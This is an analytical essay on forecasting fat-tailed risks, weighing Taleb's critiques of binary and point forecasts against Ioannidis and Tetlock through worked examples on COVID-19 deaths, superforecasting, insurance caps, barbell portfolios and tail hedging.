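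A fund can correctly forecast the average price move and still suffer a ruinous loss. Suppose it earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of the day's price move, and predicts that moves will average less than 1 over a week. If five of the seven moves are 1 and two are 0, the fund gains 2. If six are 0 and one is 5, it loses 18. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so the prediction is correct both times. Taleb uses this example to explain the collapse of XIV, an exchange-traded note that bet on low volatility and failed in February 2018.

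The probability of success and the reward for it can also move in opposite directions. If a venture's value is lognormal, the chance that it ends up worth more than its mean is Φ(−σ/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm and Φ is the cumulative Gaussian probability. With the mean held fixed, raising σ from 0.2 to 2 cuts this chance from 46 to 16 percent but raises the average value of a venture that exceeds the mean from 1.2 to 5.3 times the mean. An investor who picked ventures by their chance of success would avoid the ones with the largest payoffs when they succeed.

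Taleb uses the same distinction against psychologists who report that people overestimate small probabilities. Someone asked about deaths from botulism may be allowing for how bad an outbreak could be, so an answer that looks too high as a probability might be reasonable as an estimate of harm. This is possible, but Taleb offers no experiment showing that people answer this way.

### What a yes-or-no forecast can still contribute

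Taleb and colleagues go too far in concluding that skill at predicting P(K) "provides no information" about the expected loss. If the shape of the tail stays the same, the expected loss is proportional to P(K), so an event that becomes ten times as likely has ten times the expected loss, whatever alpha is. By comparison, assuming an alpha of 3 when it is really 1.15 understates the expected loss about fivefold. Their objection is much stronger when the shape and the probability change together, as in the venture example.

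A forecaster can also approximate the integral by estimating the chance of exceeding each of several thresholds, such as K, 2K and 4K. Taleb replies that matching an open-ended exposure exactly would take an infinite series of bets. How much this matters depends on alpha. If alpha is 3, only 1 percent of the integral comes from beyond 10K, so a few thresholds would be enough. If alpha is 1.15, 71 percent comes from beyond 10K and 35 percent from beyond 1,000K. Yes-or-no forecasts can therefore give a fair estimate of expected losses on a stock index, but not of the expected toll of an epidemic.

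When a city uses a probability to decide how large an event to prepare for, a small error in the probability can become a large error in the size. In a power law, the level exceeded with probability P is proportional to P^(−1/alpha). Halving P raises that level by 26 percent if alpha is 3, but more than triples it if alpha is 0.6, which is roughly Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for pandemics.

One clear advantage of yes-or-no questions is that heavy tails can't distort the record of right and wrong answers. For this reason, *Predictability of Extreme Events in Social Media* predicts whether attention to an item will pass a threshold, so that each item counts once, however popular it becomes.

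### The fourth quadrant

*The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) uses this distinction to map where statistics can be trusted. One axis separates simple payoffs, which depend only on whether an event happens, from complex payoffs, which depend on its size. The other axis separates thin tails from fat ones.

| | Simple payoff | Complex payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Very safe: casino bets, many medical decisions | Mostly safe: standard statistics work well |
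| Fat tails | Safe: a fixed-sum bet on a market fall | The fourth quadrant: insurance without a cap, leveraged investments, epidemics |

Taleb also treats a distribution as fat-tailed if nobody knows what its tail looks like. For the fourth quadrant, he advises changing the exposure instead of refining the forecast, because people can rarely change the distribution but can often change what they stand to lose. He also recommends keeping spare capital and other reserves that look inefficient in ordinary years.

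The map is a useful warning, but "safe" is misleading for fixed-sum bets on very rare events, because the probability of a payout can be almost impossible to estimate even when its size is limited. Taleb writes in his own essay that it takes at least 15,000 days of data to estimate the frequency of something that happens once in 5,000 days. A company that promises to pay $1 billion if such an event occurs has a simple payoff, but it could still go bankrupt because it underestimated the probability. The fixed sum removes the additional uncertainty about how large the loss will be.

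### Forecasting COVID-19

In June 2020, Taleb debated the value of forecasts with the epidemiologist John Ioannidis. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) introduced the exchange and noted that both men thought forecasting had failed. Ioannidis thought policymakers needed forecasts but considered the existing ones unreliable and too pessimistic. Taleb objected to basing decisions on any single predicted number.

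*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) collects examples of large errors. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of the US state of Georgia reopening, but 896 people died. New York expected to need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but 18,569 people were in hospital with the virus on 10 April, according to a count quoted in an earlier post by Ioannidis and colleagues. The paper attributes the failures to poor data, unrealistic assumptions and a tendency to publicize extreme forecasts, among other causes.

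Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, answered that a point forecast of deaths would have been misleading even if it had come true. In a lognormal distribution they plot, 85 percent of outcomes are below the mean, and half are below 13 percent of the mean. A forecaster who predicts the mean will therefore usually look alarmist, but predicting a typical outcome leaves out most of the expected deaths.

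They also show how a light-tailed error can become a heavy-tailed one. Suppose deaths are proportional to e^r, where r is the total growth over some period, and r follows an exponential distribution with rate λ. The chance that e^r exceeds x is the chance that r exceeds ln x, which is x^(−λ). Deaths therefore follow a power law with an alpha of λ. In their example λ is one half, which makes the expected number of deaths infinite. Real epidemics eventually run out of people to infect, so this applies only to early growth, when governments have to make their first decisions.

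An alarming forecast may also turn out wrong because it persuaded people to stay at home, which is a problem for both sides when they compare forecasts with outcomes. Some of the errors that Ioannidis and colleagues list could have arisen this way, although this can't explain why a model failed to predict the next day's deaths.

Ioannidis and colleagues replied that no serious modeller summarizes a skewed distribution with a single number, and they recommended full predictive distributions. This response is right in principle, but the statistician Andrew Gelman, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard."

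Later results support Gelman's warning. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. During the growth phases of three large waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95 percent ranges. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. The forecasters published their uncertainty, as Ioannidis recommended, but badly underestimated it. A new variant or a change in behaviour also makes a model fitted to recent weeks unreliable, so heavy-tailed noise need not be the reason.

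The two sides also disagreed about the list of 72 epidemics used for the pandemic tail estimate. Ioannidis and colleagues called the list hopelessly biased, because historians recorded the worst outbreaks and missed countless small ones. Taleb and colleagues answered that extreme value theory is designed for studying extremes, and that the list probably includes most epidemics with over 1,000 deaths. The original post by Ioannidis and colleagues had suggested that thousands of outbreaks might have killed more than 1,000 people.

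Adding thousands of small outbreaks to the list would greatly reduce the chance that any given new outbreak becomes a catastrophe, but not the average toll of the catastrophes or their number per century. Ioannidis and colleagues are therefore wrong that a tail becomes less heavy when the middle of the distribution grows. But a government that has just detected an unfamiliar virus needs to know the chance that this particular outbreak becomes a catastrophe, and an estimate based on a list without the small outbreaks would be much too high.

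Their most practical disagreement was over how much precaution was justified. Taleb and colleagues argued that people should buy insurance before there is evidence of a fire. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted strict measures at the start, when tens of millions of deaths seemed possible, but compared a prolonged lockdown to fire insurance that costs more than the house. They added that anyone who plans for the worst case of the disease should also consider the worst case of the measures against it. I think they are right that both risks should be examined, even when the tails are heavy.

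By 8 June 2020, about 410,000 people had died of COVID-19, according to Ioannidis and colleagues. The World Health Organization later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, including deaths that the pandemic caused indirectly (PAHO, *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022). The early toll was a poor guide to the eventual one, which favours Taleb's call for early action but doesn't show which measures were worthwhile.

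### Tetlock and superforecasting

In the same paper, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called "superforecasting" a "masquerade", referring to the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who runs tournaments in which people estimate the probabilities of political and economic events. Taleb and Tetlock had once worked together on the difference between binary and continuous predictions. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), they warned that yes-or-no bets capture most real exposures poorly and that using them as a hedge "can be disastrous".

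Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team beat the simple average of the crowd. It trained people to avoid common biases, rewarded careful reasoning in teams and prediction markets, put the best forecasters together in elite teams, and improved the algorithms that combined their answers.

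The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report that the project's average scores on more than 400 questions over four years were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of its rivals. The rivals included an official control group, competing research teams and a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

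This is strong evidence that training and selection improve probability estimates for fairly ordinary events. The organizers chose questions about events that experts gave a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues say they never intended to estimate tails, and that nobody has tested whether superforecasters can adapt to tail risks.

Such a test would be slow. Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster states 1 percent while another states 0.1 percent. The second is wrong by a factor of ten, but the expected difference in their Brier scores is 0.00008. It would take about 2,000 independent questions for that difference to reach two standard errors. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score, which penalizes missed rare events much more heavily, but the test would still take about 1,100 questions. If applied to yes-or-no answers, neither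 score would depend on whether the event killed a thousand people or a hundred million.

Tetlock and colleagues argue that the two approaches are complementary. Forecasters can improve the trade-off between missed threats and false alarms, while policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. In their illustration, a policymaker who wants to catch half of all real threats would get false alarms in 16 percent of harmless cases with superforecasters and 31 percent with ordinary forecasters. Catching 99 percent of threats would raise those rates to 90 and 96 percent. Forecasting skill therefore helps the most cautious policymakers least, which partly supports Taleb.

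A society cannot choose which risks to guard against without judging how probable they are. Critics have imagined catastrophes from genetically modified crops and from the Large Hadron Collider, and no society can act on every such story. Dismissing some as too implausible requires a tacit judgement of probability. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo recognize that there are "frivolous risk claims", and limit their precautions to systemic risks that multiply, as infections do. That rule excludes many worries, but someone still has to judge how likely a new technology or virus is to behave this way.

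In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues denied that the joint paper had called the two approaches complementary. They said it had argued the opposite, and that this was why Taleb refused to join the IARPA project. The joint paper's abstract says that binary bets make poor hedges, but that does not rule out using binary forecasts as early warnings. In a separate working paper, *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb accepts that people can become good at binary predictions if they get rapid feedback. He worries that practising them may leave people "oblivious to catastrophic vanilla exposure".

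Each side chose an example that suited its argument. Taleb and colleagues asked whether raising the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent would change any decision. Tetlock and colleagues asked what a US president should have done in late 2019 if warnings had raised the probability of a pandemic from 1 to 10 percent. If the distribution of losses given the event stays the same, the first change raises the expected loss by 13 percent and the second raises it tenfold. Better probabilities can therefore matter a great deal, but mostly when the old ones were badly wrong.

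Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to publish the results of his tail-hedging strategies. Taleb and colleagues refused to treat a single track record as evidence for a mathematical claim, and asked why superforecasters weren't rich if they were so good at forecasting. Both sides also have commercial ties. Taleb is affiliated with Universa, and he and his colleagues thank its founder, Mark Spitznagel, in their 2023 reply. Tetlock and Mellers co-founded Good Judgment Inc., which sells forecasts and training. Neither firm's profits would show whether a yes-or-no forecast is enough to estimate an expected loss.

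### What a cap on losses achieves

Taleb's advice to change the exposure has a sound mathematical basis. Suppose a loss has already passed K and an insurer must pay the amount above K. The next table gives the average payment with no limit and with a cap that excludes any part of the loss above 10K.

| Alpha | Average payment, no cap | Average payment, loss capped at 10K |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50K | 0.495K |
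| 1.2 | 5K | 1.8K |
| 1.1 | 10K | 2.1K |
| 0.6 | infinite | 3.8K |

An insurer that cannot tell an alpha of 1.1 from 1.2 may misjudge the average payment by a factor of two without a cap, but by only about 11 percent with the cap. Even when alpha is 0.6, the capped average is finite and fairly modest. A cap helps most when the tail is very heavy, and makes almost no difference to the average when alpha is 3.

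The insurer still has to estimate how often losses pass K, and a single event that triggers many capped contracts can ruin it. Taleb mentions this second problem in a footnote. A cap also leaves someone else to bear the rest of the loss. If a flood causes $10 billion of damage and insurers have limited their payments to $2 billion, homeowners or taxpayers bear the other $8 billion. Limited liability similarly caps the losses of a bank's shareholders, which can encourage the bank to take more risk. A cap reduces the total harm only if it reduces how much is at stake, for example by leading people to build fewer houses on the flood plain.

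### Barbells and the price of crash insurance

For investors, Taleb recommends a "barbell", with most of the money in very safe assets such as short-term government debt and a small share in highly volatile ones. An investor with 90 percent in safe assets and 10 percent in speculative ones can lose no more than about 10 percent, and this limit doesn't depend on any estimate of the tail. But the limit holds only until the investor restores the 90–10 split after a loss. An investor who loses the speculative part every year and restores the split each time will have about 35 percent of the original sum after ten years, before interest. Inflation can also reduce the value of the safe part, and the investor gives up most of the return that shares would usually have earned.

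Another approach is to keep the shares and buy put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price. A put is far out of the money if that price is well below today's. Until the options expire, an investor who holds a share index and buys enough puts at 20 percent below its current level can lose at most 20 percent plus the cost of the options. Most of these options expire worthless, so the investor regularly pays for an occasional large gain.

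Antti Ilmanen, of the investment firm AQR, reviewed the long-run evidence in 2012 and found that selling financial insurance had been profitable in many markets, while buying protection against catastrophes had earned poor returns. One explanation is that investors dislike crashes enough to overpay for protection. Taleb's work suggests that a record of selling insurance looks too good if it contains no sufficiently large crash or leaves out the sellers who went bankrupt. This objection is reasonable, but it can't show that options are cheap. AQR has a commercial interest in the question because it sells other strategies for limiting losses.

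Even an overpriced option can raise a portfolio's compound growth. Suppose shares gain 8 percent in 19 years out of 20 and lose 50 percent in the other, and an option that protects against the crash costs 1 percent of the portfolio every year. A fairly priced option would pay 20 percent of the portfolio in the crash. If it pays only 15 percent, the buyer loses a quarter of the premiums on average, but the portfolio's compound growth rises from 3.9 to 4.3 percent a year. The payment arrives when the portfolio has shrunk, so less later growth is needed to recover from the crash. If the option pays only 10 percent, growth is slightly lower than without it.

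Universa makes a similar case for its funds, and told investors that its hedge had returned 3,612 percent in March 2020. US shares fell by about 12 percent that month, so a hedge worth about a third of 1 percent of a share portfolio would have offset the fall. But that return does not include the premiums that clients had paid in earlier, quieter years. Taleb and colleagues say that qualified investors can see Universa's audited record, but without a public record, outsiders cannot calculate the hedge's cost over a full cycle.

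CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, ended its tail-hedging programme shortly before the crash of 2020 because it considered the hedges too expensive and too hard to scale up. According to press reports, the Universa position alone would have paid more than $1 billion. That was about a quarter of 1 percent of the fund's roughly $400 billion, so the hedge would have offset only a small part of its losses on shares. The unlucky timing does not prove that the decision was wrong, since the cost of the premiums has to be judged over many years.

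A practical weakness of hedging with options is that the investor has to keep paying for them. After several calm years, the premiums look like waste, and managers have to defend them with an estimate of how likely and how severe a crash is. Borrowing less also limits losses and needs no premium, although it reduces returns in good years. For a highly leveraged fund like Long-Term Capital Management, borrowing less would have been a much simpler protection than a better estimate of the tail.
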